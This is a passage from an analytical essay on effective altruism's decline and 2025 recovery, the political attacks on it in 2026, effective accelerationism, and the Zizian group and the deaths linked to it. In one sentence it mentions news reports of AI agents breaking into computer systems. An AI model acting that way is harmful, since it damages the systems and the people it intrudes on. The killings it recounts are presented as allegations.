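A more serious objection is that the least satisfied people had already left and never saw the questionnaire. Suppose a tenth of the community had left by the end of 2023 and would have rated it 4. Including them would lower the follow-up average from 6.77 to about 6.5. If a fifth had left, the average would be about 6.2, and the fall since 2020 would be twice the recorded one.

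The answers offer weak evidence that the unhappiest people were missing from the second survey. Between the two surveys, more people gave ratings of 3 to 5, but the number giving a 2 hardly changed and the number giving a 1 fell to almost zero. If the community was growing less happy, one would expect more of the lowest scores. The bias could also run the other way, since angry people may be especially keen to fill in a survey about a scandal. Rethink Priorities acknowledged both possibilities.

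Other records from the period support the more pessimistic reading. Giving What We Can had fewer donors in 2023 than in 2022. It also received fewer new pledges around the turn of 2024 than a year earlier, when FTX had just collapsed and Giving What We Can had paused its campaigns. Subscriptions to the Centre's newsletter fell slightly. These declines came even though ChatGPT had made AI risk front-page news, which should have helped a movement that had been warning about it for years.

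Departures alone can't explain the numbers, though. The average fell among those who stayed, whereas evaporative cooling would have raised it. Among people who answered both surveys, it fell by 0.41 points, although the sample was so small that the true change could be close to zero.

The losses may also have shifted the movement towards AI. Members who favoured longtermist causes, including AI, were more satisfied in 2022 and more likely to expect to stay, while those who favoured global health had more concerns about FTX. One reader of the results predicted a smaller, more longtermist and "hardcore" movement. Another pointed out that the differences were modest. For instance, less involved members averaged about 4.2 on a seven-point scale when asked whether the community should look very different, and more involved members averaged about 3.7.

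### Why people leave movements

Researchers have found that friendships are one of several influences on who leaves a movement, as they are on who joins. In the 1990s the sociologist Rickard Sandell studied membership records from a Swedish temperance organization and found that members were more likely to quit when people close to them had quit. Miller McPherson and colleagues found that in ordinary voluntary groups in Nebraska, friendships inside a group prolonged membership and friendships outside it shortened it.

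Movements can also fail through burnout. Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski interviewed 22 American human rights and social justice activists who had burned out, and many described a culture in which taking care of oneself was seen as selfish. Effective altruism is at risk of the same problem, because its members compare the price of a holiday with the number of malaria nets the money would buy.

A moral shock is an event that outrages people enough to make them act. James Jasper and Jane Poulsen used the idea in 1995 to explain how animal rights groups recruited people who had no friends in the movement. The same kind of shock can drive members out if their own leaders cause it. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left demanding religious groups, including the Unification Church, and concluded that some left because their leaders failed to live up to their own ideals. Others had stopped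 believing that the group could change the world.

Effective altruists have studied the loss of committed members, which they call "value drift". In 2018 Joey Savoie, a charity founder, reviewed 38 people he had known as committed effective altruists in 2013 and judged that about half had dropped out within five years. Those who had devoted more of their money or time were more likely to remain. The sample is small and drawn from one person's acquaintances, but it includes people who left, and it shows that the movement was losing many members long before FTX. In the 2022 survey, by contrast, 84 percent of respondents expected still to be involved in three years, and only 5 percent thought they probably wouldn't be. These answers are weak evidence of retention because people are poor judges of whether they will stay, and those about to leave seldom answer surveys.

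### Which reasons dominated after FTX

No single reason for dissatisfaction stood out in the follow-up survey. Of the 304 people who gave reasons, 22 percent called the choice of causes very important, 20 percent leadership, 19 percent diversity and fairness, and 18 percent scandals. Thirteen percent named FTX specifically. Sixteen percent named an excessive focus on AI and the long-term future, but most of them had also named the choice of causes.

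Many of these complaints were years old, so their growth after 2022 is puzzling. One of the researchers suggested that members had long deferred to the central organizations, and that the scandal made them more willing to listen to other criticism. If he is right, the FTX collapse did more damage than the 13 percent figure indicates.

Few respondents seem to have lost their beliefs. 2.5 percent had stopped donating, and 6.3 percent had permanently stopped promoting the movement's ideas or projects. By far the most common change, made by 31 percent, was to stop saying "EA" while still promoting its projects. They were disillusioned with the movement or embarrassed by it, but still held its beliefs.

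There is less evidence on burnout. In 2022, 37 percent of respondents thought their involvement had improved their mental health and 16 percent thought it had harmed it. The most involved members were more likely to report either effect. Nobody asked whether people had left because their friends had. In 2026, one member who works on causes other than AI complained that the community offered people working on those causes less professional and social support than in 2022, and that it was hard to befriend people whose basic beliefs were drifting away from your own. That suggests the growing focus on AI may be weakening some ties, but it's a single account.

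All these answers come from people still close enough to the movement to take its survey. They explain why members were unhappy, which may not be why former members left. Someone who moved to another city, had children and lost touch wouldn't appear in the data.

### The recovery of 2025

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that the number of people taking part in its programmes grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. The Centre had aimed for 7.5 to 10 percent. It sorts people into tiers by how deeply they are involved, and every tier grew.

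| Examples of what counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading three pages of the movement's website | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Finishing an online course or attending a regional conference | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Attending an EA Global conference | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Going on to a recognized high-impact job | 2,250 | 2,700 |

The growth at the top of the table is weak evidence of commitment. More than 40,000 of the 58,000 people read at least three pages of a website, and many may have done nothing else. Conference attendance is stronger evidence because people have to apply, and it rose by 28 percent at EA Global. The last row is partly an estimate because a data supplier's problems stopped the count in November.

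The Centre counts people who use its own services, so its figures miss donors and researchers who have no contact with it. Growth in these figures could also reflect better marketing by the Centre rather than a growing movement. The Centre worked to grow that year by expanding its conferences, improving its emails and launching new courses. Its total spending rose by only 0.4 percent on a like-for-like basis, so higher spending alone doesn't explain the growth.

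Activity on the EA Forum, where members argue about what the movement should do, stayed flat. About 1,800 people both read the Forum regularly and wrote something there each year. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, a departing member of the Centre's staff was proud of hitting the growth targets but had mixed feelings about the shift away from community building. The writer argued that growth helps people put effective altruism into practice, and that focusing on growth makes sense if the other half of the project, working out how to do the most good, is already healthy.

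The pledges are a better sign of mobilization, though a small one. People at the movement's 2025 conferences took 151 full pledges and 205 trial ones. Giving What We Can estimates that a full pledge leads to $15,000 of extra giving over its lifetime, and it counts a trial pledge as a tenth of a full one. By that estimate, the year's conference pledges are worth about $2.6 million, or about 0.2 percent of what the six big grantmakers gave that year.

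The Centre also says that morale has improved and that members are more willing to be seen as effective altruists. One job applicant had avoided putting the movement on her CV until she read a staff member's April Fools' post mocking people who call themselves "EA-adjacent". She then applied for a job at the Centre. Many of those who stopped calling themselves effective altruists after FTX may never have left the movement, so part of the recovery could be old members openly identifying with it again.

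### The attacks of 2026

In September 2026, after several leading figures in AI had called for slower development, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. "Americanism, not effective altruism," the Department of War posted on X. Scribner reported that Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and that the president's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. Trump himself said the idea that AI could take over was a hoax. A White House memo accused the movement of putting shrimp before families, a reference to members who try to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how officials cast effective altruists as the enemy.

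The hostility had begun by February, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained about "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The EA Forum post *Department of War* reproduces his statement. Nolan and Forlini present his complaint alongside the September remarks.

Left-wing writers also criticized the movement, for different reasons. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it because it justified hoarding wealth. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complained that much of the movement's money now goes to other effective altruists. Four years after FTX collapsed, the article also reported an uproar over Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, which had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda and a convicted fraudster.

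The movement's public replies were mostly mild. Robinson told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and he treated the attention as a chance to explain them. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Singer was angrier, accusing the administration of bad faith and contrasting the lives donors had saved with the deaths he said its cuts to foreign aid had caused.

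Members disagreed about whether to fight back. The author, a political conservative, called the campaign worse than FTX in the discussion under *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* and asked whether the main organizations were "asleep at the wheel". Others said that responding would only draw more attacks, or that doing good was the best answer. One commenter suspected that some leaders welcomed the attacks because an enemy like Trump would attract young people on the left. The author thought this would be a disaster because it would turn a movement that had tried for 15 years to stay non-partisan into another left-wing cause.

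### Whether hostility helped or hurt

In 1956 the sociologist Lewis Coser argued that conflict with outsiders draws a group together, provided that its members already agree on the basics. If they don't, a threat can divide them further. Effective altruists agree on a good deal, but they disagree about how to respond to a political enemy, as the quarrel over partisanship shows. Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX gave members a reason to doubt their leaders' judgment because he was an effective altruist himself. An insult from an administration that few of them support gives them no such reason, though a leader who stays silent may still disappoint them.

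There is little evidence of what happened after the September campaign. Robinson said "We're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at the New York conference in mid-October. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the conferences had been growing since 2025, well before the campaign. People had presumably also planned to attend before it began.

Wikipedia page views suggest that the attacks aroused much less curiosity than the FTX collapse did, and somewhat less than the OpenAI board's brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023, which the press had also linked to the movement. The Forum poster replied that the people Trump had stirred up were unlikely to check an encyclopedia. This objection is reasonable, because page views measure how many people want to learn about the movement, and a smear can spread among people who don't.

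Polls don't settle the matter either. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and they write that opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. If so, the administration had failed to discredit the fear. But there were also many news reports that autumn of AI agents breaking into computer systems, which could have alarmed people whatever the White House posted. People can also fear AI without having any opinion of effective altruism.

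Singer cites The Economist for the claim that most people who are familiar with the movement's ideas support it, but there may be very few such people. In a YouGov poll from before the attacks, 22 percent of Americans said they were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* describes an earlier survey of 6,130 people in which 19 percent claimed to have heard of it, but only 2.6 percent seemed to have actually heard of it under the strictest checks. So most Americans who heard about effective altruism from the administration in September had probably never heard of it before, and we can't infer much about what they will think from the approval of those who already knew it.

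Membership figures for the whole of 2026 will provide a rough test. The Centre set its target of 10 to 15 percent growth at the start of the year, before any of the attacks, and deliberately chose a target below its 2025 growth. But even a large surplus or shortfall would be hard to attribute to the White House, because 2026 also brought new courses, growing public fear of AI and a Netflix series about FTX.

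## The rise and fading of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) took its name from effective altruism as a joke. Its founders wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, and they thought that warnings about its dangers were driving talented engineers to despair. By the end of 2023, several of Silicon Valley's best-known investors had endorsed the movement. In 2026, few people still used the label, but investors were spending tens of millions of dollars to keep AI regulation light, and the White House largely agreed with them.

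The word "accelerationism" is older than the e/acc movement. The philosopher Nick Land argued from the 1990s that capitalism and machine intelligence were merging into a process that would leave humanity behind. QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026) calls this idea much darker than what either terrorists or technologists now mean by the word. The terrorists are mainly neo-Nazis who hope to hasten the collapse of society through violence, an aim e/acc does not share. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, was still publishing studies of these neo-Nazis in November 2026.

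### The argument from physics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by two of the founders writing as Beff Jezos and bayeslord, sets out the doctrine. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, that matter with a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself into forms that absorb more of it. It concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use). Living things do this, and do more of it when they multiply. Intelligence speeds the process up, because an organism that recognizes patterns finds resources sooner. The essay describes companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that sends resources where they are most useful.

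Effective accelerationists base their case against regulation on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulation slows adaptation by narrowing the range of things that companies try. They also think that officials can't predict a chaotic economy well enough to steer it. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and hasten what they call the technocapital singularity.

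The physics supports a weaker claim. The theorem behind England's work compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards. The ratio is e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the entropy produced and k is Boltzmann's constant. This implies that processes that produce a lot of entropy are very hard to reverse, but not that the universe tends toward whichever future produces the most. Producing entropy also doesn't require intelligence, since a forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than a living forest does.

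The argument for variety based on Fisher's theorem assumes that no single failure would kill everyone, which is what the two sides disagree about. Variety helps a population because the unfit die out and the others carry on, much as other firms carry on when one goes bankrupt. If a single experiment with AI could kill everyone, nobody would be left to adapt.

Even if the movement's physics were right, a fact about where the universe is heading would not give anyone a reason to help it along. David Hume pointed out this gap between "is" and "ought" in the eighteenth century. A reader who commented on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the will of the universe is for her body to nourish younger living things. Supporters sometimes reply that resisting the universe is futile, but if nobody could slow AI down, it wouldn't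 need a movement to speed it up. If people can change the pace, they need a reason to prefer a faster one. The founders' reason is that they value more intelligence in the universe. That is a moral judgment, and people who want the intelligence to be human, or at least friendly to humans, can reject it without disputing any physics.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) gave a better argument, which doesn't rely on thermodynamics. He wrote that AI could cure diseases and prevent accidents, so slowing it down would let people die, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million more deaths. But if the delay also lowered the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than 0.075 percentage points, it would prevent more deaths than it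 caused, on average. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible, or that delay would not reduce it, can reasonably want to go faster. Many people who sympathize with e/acc seem to reason this way.

### From late-night talk to a nightclub

The founders met on Twitter Spaces, the platform's live audio chats, in conversations among five to twenty people at three or four in the morning. They described this to Andreessen in early 2023, in a discussion recorded in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Beff Jezos said that friends of his had become depressed from reading too much LessWrong, and that he had designed e/acc as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity". Bayeslord feared that people like Sam Bankman-Fried were gaining the power to bring in something like the worldwide surveillance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed as a defence against catastrophic inventions.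 The group published short principles because its members were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals. Bayeslord thought the principles' vagueness had helped, since it gave critics less to attack.

Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022. The movement gained a much larger audience from the release of ChatGPT that November and from a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the movement's appeal as a reaction to years of public anger at the technology industry, which would explain why it attracted people who did not work on AI. In an informal Twitter poll, supporters split about evenly between left and right.

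Andreessen published his manifesto on 16 October 2023. He listed Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism and named "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralize society. Three weeks later, hundreds of people partied in a San Francisco nightclub under a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". Roose called the event the movement's coming-out party in *The Automation Race*. On 1 December, Baker-White (2023) revealed in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and now ran a computer hardware company called Extropic. This did not seem to discourage his followers.

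### What it mobilized

Nobody seems to have counted how many people put "e/acc" in their online profiles. Baker-White wrote that several dozen prominent Silicon Valley figures had begun to align themselves with the movement. Verdon's account had 67,100 followers when he lost his anonymity, according to the newsletter Dirt, but following an account takes almost no effort, and some of those followers were presumably journalists and opponents. There were hackathons and parties in the San Francisco Bay Area and elsewhere, but there are no overall attendance figures. The hundreds at the nightclub are also weak evidence of commitment, because some may have come to see the musician Grimes, who was the DJ.

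Extropic raised more than $14 million in its first funding round, according to Deep Tech Week's *Beff Jezos*, a speaker biography. There is no figure for how much AI investment e/acc caused, and it would be hard to estimate because venture capitalists already had a financial reason to invest. The movement was also connected to lobbying through Alliance for the Future, a Washington group that Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau* described as closely linked to e/acc. The article was about racist and sexist remarks by Chau, whom the group now lists as a former director. It is unclear how much the group spent on lobbying.

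In 2026 Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, asked whether e/acc had ever been more than a handful of people. She had noticed that a documentary about AI gave Verdon a lot of screen time as a representative of the optimists. The three or so supporters she had talked to each held unusual views, and she could find no set of beliefs they shared. She suspected that the movement looked bigger than it was because journalists needed a colourful opponent for AI safety, trolls enjoyed playing the villain, and people upset by e/acc kept talking about it.

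Some of those who replied to Grace agreed that e/acc had been a brief fashion. One pointed out that large meetups in London had stopped, and another that supporters had nothing to do except post. Others objected that she was looking for the wrong thing. A man whom Verdon had inspired said he knew many supporters who didn't use the name, and several people thought that most of the technology industry held roughly e/acc views without spending hours defending them on forums. Counting these people makes e/acc much larger, but it stretches the term to cover anyone who expects AI to be useful and doesn't fear it. Such people may never have heard of Verdon, and many don't expect a singularity. If a supporter is someone who accepted the founders' doctrine, Grace is probably right that there were few, though her sample is tiny and a researcher on AI risk is unlikely to meet many of them.

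### Successors, masters and defenders

Supporters disagreed about what would happen to people. The founders profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" in the *Notes*, and Verdon counts himself among the post-humanists, who expect intelligence to leave biology behind to reach the stars. Critics took this as consent to human extinction. Peter Park, an AI safety advocate, told Roose that e/acc was "inspired by replacing humanity with AI". The founders saw no danger of a future full of intelligent machines without consciousness, because they thought conscious intelligence would outcompete the unconscious kind. They gave no evidence for this, and nothing in thermodynamics implies that a conscious machine captures more energy than an unconscious one.

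Andreessen borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but said that the machine "works for us" and that people would always be the masters of technology. He and Verdon could oppose the same regulations while hoping for quite different futures. The movement's founders, Verdon and Bayeslord, both said repeatedly that they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called this work valuable "reliability engineering", a view closer to that of many safety researchers than the nightclub banner suggests.

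Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a rival called d/acc. The "d" stands for several words, and Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), the record of a one-day summit, mentions defence, decentralization, democracy and "differential" progress. The idea is to speed up technologies that protect people, such as pandemic defences and more secure software, so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. There is no sign that Buterin ever belonged to e/acc, so his proposal is not quite a schism.

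Verdon and Buterin debated in 2026. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarizes Buterin's position as a call to accelerate more carefully, to avoid concentrating power or losing control. According to a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a central question was whether anyone can steer AI progress. The founders' *Notes* imply that nobody can, but they argue against central planners who try to control a whole economy. Buterin only needs to move money and talent towards some technologies ahead of others, as governments do when they pay for vaccine research. His harder problem is that many technologies help both defenders and attackers. For example, an AI that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

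### Money against regulation

In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. They wanted a single, light set of national rules that would override stricter state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would also counter arguments for regulation from researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

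The network claims to have raised much more than its public filings show. It told the news site NOTUS that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its federal filing showed $50.3 million. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) put the claimed total at more than $140 million by April. *Leading the Future*, a Citation Needed tracker that draws on disclosed donations, counts $80.8 million. The rest may consist of pledges or of gifts to an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Four people gave $75 million of the money the tracker could trace: Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a pledge of about $100 million from another group, Innovation Council Action.

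The network's biggest target was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Public First, an Anthropic-backed rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which observers attributed to public dislike of AI. Leading the Future spent heavily in only one such race, South Carolina's Senate race, where its candidate lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’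 biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

### Why the label faded

One explanation is that e/acc was an online identity that required no pledges or career changes. Like Way of the Future, it demanded no sacrifices that might have bound its members to one another. A founder who was working on an AI company before adding "e/acc" to a profile did the same work after removing it. The label also made its users stand out less once everyone was talking about AI. After the FTX collapse, many effective altruists stopped using the label "EA" but continued the movement's projects, whereas e/acc had few projects of its own to continue.

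The other explanation is that e/acc dissolved because more powerful people took up its aims. Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and that December he ordered officials to challenge state AI laws. His administration's attacks on "doomers" in 2026 sounded much like the founders' attacks on "decels", their word for people who want to slow technology down. Some of the people overlap too. Andreessen is one of Leading the Future's largest donors, and the investor Joe Lonsdale, another donor, had Verdon on his podcast and called e/acc "the antidote" to pessimism about technology. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) argues that once-fringe beliefs about AI now pass for settled fact, while people ignore the stranger ones. But its main example, the belief that AI is the most transformative technology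 of all time, is one that e/acc shares with its opponents.

The overlap does not show that e/acc caused any of this. Leading the Future openly copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. Andreessen reportedly moved towards Trump in good part because of a proposed tax on billionaires, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats the philosophy as a thin cover for the industry's old impulses, and Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), written by a follower of the older accelerationism, dismisses it as rebranded market optimism. If they are right, the investors already had these aims before e/acc. The investors also left out some of e/acc's aims. The crowd at the nightclub wanted open AI that no big corporation controlled, but one of the largest donors to Leading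 the Future is the president of OpenAI.

Timing could help separate the two explanations. If people were already dropping the label in 2024, they can't have done so because Trump's victory made it unnecessary. But without a count of profiles over time, nobody can say when the decline began. The first explanation still has better support, because it accounts for how easily supporters left whether or not their side was winning. The second explains why their leaving mattered so little to the investors, who could pay for a political campaign without them.

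But money has not made the cause popular. In October 2023 the columnist Ezra Klein warned that treating so much of society with contempt would "turn people against the politics and policies of growth" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The voters who rejected data centres in 2026 were mostly worried about things like electricity bills and water, and probably few of them had read a post by Beff Jezos. Still, the movement had set out to make people enthusiastic about technology, and it left its wealthy allies with very little public enthusiasm to draw on.

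## The Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths

Unlike supporters of e/acc, who could leave the movement by editing an online profile, the people around Ziz LaSota lived together in boats and trucks, and many cut themselves off from old friends. Investigators link the group to six deaths between November 2022 and January 2025. By November 2026 there was no report of a conviction in any of them, so most accounts of who killed whom are still allegations.

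Outsiders coined the name "Zizians". LaSota's lawyers say she rejects it and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). Members also deny having a leader, though the authorities describe LaSota as one.

### The break with the rationalists

LaSota, a programmer from Alaska, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016, hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe. She took workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer thinking. Because rents were very high, she and some friends tried living on boats. By 2019 she had fallen out with CFAR and with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research organization. She accused them of betraying their mission and of mistreating transgender women like her. That November, she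 and three others put on robes and masks and blocked the way into a CFAR reunion north of San Francisco. Police arrested all four, who later sued over their treatment in custody. It was a small schism, with LaSota claiming that the older organizations had abandoned their purpose and that she was still pursuing it.

On her blog, LaSota treated the killing of animals for food as mass murder and most people as accomplices. She thought the two halves of a brain could be different people, with different genders and moral characters. She expected a superintelligent AI to settle the fate of every creature that can suffer, so she thought it mattered enormously who shaped its values. In her view, an AI that served meat-eaters might keep animals in misery forever. She also worried about Roko's Basilisk, a vengeful AI from a LessWrong thought experiment.

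Another of the group's beliefs came from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Yudkowsky and others had asked how an agent should act when others can predict its choices, as one computer program might by reading another's code. If people know that an agent never gives in to threats, fewer of them will threaten it. Brennan reports in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* that the Zizians held an obscure version of this theory, in which the right response to a threat is always to escalate.

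Always fighting threats is usually a bad rule for daily life. If a person loses 10 by giving in to a threat and 1,000 by fighting it, giving in to 100 threats loses as much as fighting one. Always fighting therefore breaks even only if it deters 99 of the 100 threats. The policy can't deter people who haven't heard of it, and a landlord or a police officer usually hasn't. The police also can't easily back down from an armed suspect.

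### The deaths of 2022 to 2025

In August 2022 the Coast Guard searched San Francisco Bay after a report that LaSota had fallen from a boat. An obituary followed, but she was alive. According to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), the authorities allege that she faked her death to escape charges from the 2019 protest.

Several members were then living on land in Vallejo, California, that belonged to Curtis Lind, who was trying to evict them over unpaid rent. Prosecutors say tenants attacked him on 13 November 2022. He shot and killed Emma Borhanian, a member of the group, and survived with severe stab wounds.

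On New Year's Eve, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko in their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. It was the thirtieth birthday of their only child, Michelle, who was estranged from them and living in Vermont. Tanner Rouse, the district attorney, says Rita texted Michelle that day to apologize for the rift. Hours later, a neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car pulling up and a voice shouting "Mom!"

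Lind was due to be the main witness against the tenants, but on 17 January 2025 someone stabbed him to death. Three days later, US Border Patrol agents stopped a car in Coventry, Vermont. Teresa Youngblut was driving, with Ophelia Bauckholt (legally Felix) as a passenger. Prosecutors say Youngblut opened fire. Agent David Maland died, and another agent wounded Youngblut and killed Bauckholt.

| Who died | Who faces charges | Latest known stage |
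|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack on Lind | Trial postponed several times by February 2026; Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty |
| Richard and Rita Zajko | Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026; she denies any part |
| Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| David Maland | Teresa Youngblut | Not-guilty plea; hearing set for 23 November 2026 |
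| Ophelia Bauckholt | No known charges | A border agent fired the fatal shots |

Youngblut could face execution if convicted. *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'* (Keays, 2026) describes a hearing in late September, the first in more than a year, where the judge complained about how slowly the two sides were exchanging evidence.

The case against Michelle Zajko is circumstantial but detailed. In ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026), Rouse alleges that shell casings from the house matched casings in Zajko's Vermont backyard, where someone had fired practice rounds. Rouse also alleges that her phone held a list of mistakes made in the killing, such as leaving the casings behind, and that she and an accomplice had arranged for somebody to send texts from their phones while they were away. "We don't have a smoking gun," Rouse said. Zajko suggested in a court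 filing that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. After a suicide, one would expect to find the gun beside the body, but the police have never found it. No court has yet tested any of this evidence.

Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. Police arrested her in February 2025 in the woods of western Maryland, along with Zajko and another associate, Daniel Blank. All three face state charges of trespassing and of illegally possessing guns and drugs. Their trial was postponed from February to June 2026, and the charges were still pending late that month. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing guns while a fugitive. A judge granted her lawyers' request to have her mental competence evaluated, and in November Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would conduct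 her own defence.

### Why a few end-time groups turn violent

In the 1990s, the sociologist Thomas Robbins and the psychologist Dick Anthony divided the causes of violence in fringe religions into internal and external ones. The internal causes include isolation, a belief that the world is split between absolute good and absolute evil, and a leader whose authority rests on personal charisma. This authority is fragile because no office or rulebook supports it, and a leader who fears losing it may demand more of members or point to new enemies. Some groups also come to believe that ordinary morality doesn't bind them. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, taught that killing someone could benefit the victim's soul.

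The sociologist John Hall, who studied Jonestown, put more weight on a group's opponents. In his view, isolation and an apocalyptic outlook make a group capable of violence, but it usually turns violent only when a conflict with outsiders escalates. Defectors from Jonestown and relatives of its residents campaigned against the settlement, attracted press coverage, and persuaded a congressman, Leo Ryan, to visit in November 1978. Gunmen from the group killed Ryan and four others as they tried to leave, and more than 900 people died at Jonestown the same day. Hall and his colleagues also recognized a second pattern, in which people die without much outside pressure on the group. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves because they expected to move on to a higher existence.

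None of Wessinger's three situations fits the Zizians well. No force besieged them, and there is no sign that they planned to overthrow the government. They were fragile, with little money, no permanent home and several members in jail or in hiding. But nobody has shown how the killing of a landlord or of two parents would have saved any of the group's goals.

### The inner factors

Isolation is the best-supported explanation. Several people told Brennan that the main sign that someone had become a Zizian was that they vanished from the internet for a few months and then turned up in the news as a murder suspect. People who see only fellow believers have nobody to tell them that an idea is mad. But some of the isolation resulted from the violence, because several people around LaSota had good reason to hide after the deaths of late 2022.

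The evidence for absolute obedience is weak. Before his arrest, Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he killed Lind, he may have done so without orders. Zajko's case doesn't yet settle the question, because Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, quotes Rouse as saying that Zajko did not act alone but that "we do not know who her co-conspirators were".

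The record also cannot establish whether LaSota was a fragile leader in Robbins and Anthony's sense. That would require evidence that she feared losing her followers and raised her demands in response. According to Brennan, the group has no former members who could describe this happening. The competency evaluation won't provide the evidence either, because it covers only whether a defendant can understand the proceedings and take part in them.

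There is more evidence that members had put aside ordinary morality, at least in theory. Brennan thinks the violence happened "really actually because" of the decision theory, and that isolation only made the theory seem more plausible. Members had argued for it seriously and coherently for years before anyone died. But Brennan also calls any claim about the group's inner life "inherently speculative", which is hard to reconcile with her confidence about the cause. The interviewees were mostly from rationalist circles, where taking ideas seriously is a virtue, so they may be quick to explain behaviour by ideas.

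The rule also predicts more violence than occurred. If members always escalated when threatened, other encounters with the police should have turned violent, as the one in Vermont did. The 2019 protest, where four people stood together in masks, ended in arrests. In January 2023, Pennsylvania police briefly took Zajko into custody at a hotel and charged LaSota with obstructing the murder investigation, apparently without a fight. In Maryland, the group had tactical gear and ammunition on their gun belts, but a state trooper testified that LaSota told him they were willing to leave. Prosecutors accuse Zajko of resisting arrest there, but nobody fired a shot. The theory may have made violence easier to justify, but something else must explain why it broke out on some occasions and not on others.

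### The outer factors

Police pressure played a part in the Vermont shooting. According to a defence filing reported in *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026), officers had been watching Youngblut and Bauckholt since 14 January. A hotel worker had called the police about a couple in black tactical clothing. On the day of the shooting, according to the filing, an agent told Maland to make a "pretextual" stop, in which officers use a minor matter as an excuse to investigate something else. If that is right, it could matter a great deal to the trial, but it would not show who fired first or why. The police had no known part in the events leading up to the attack on Lind or the Zajkos' deaths.

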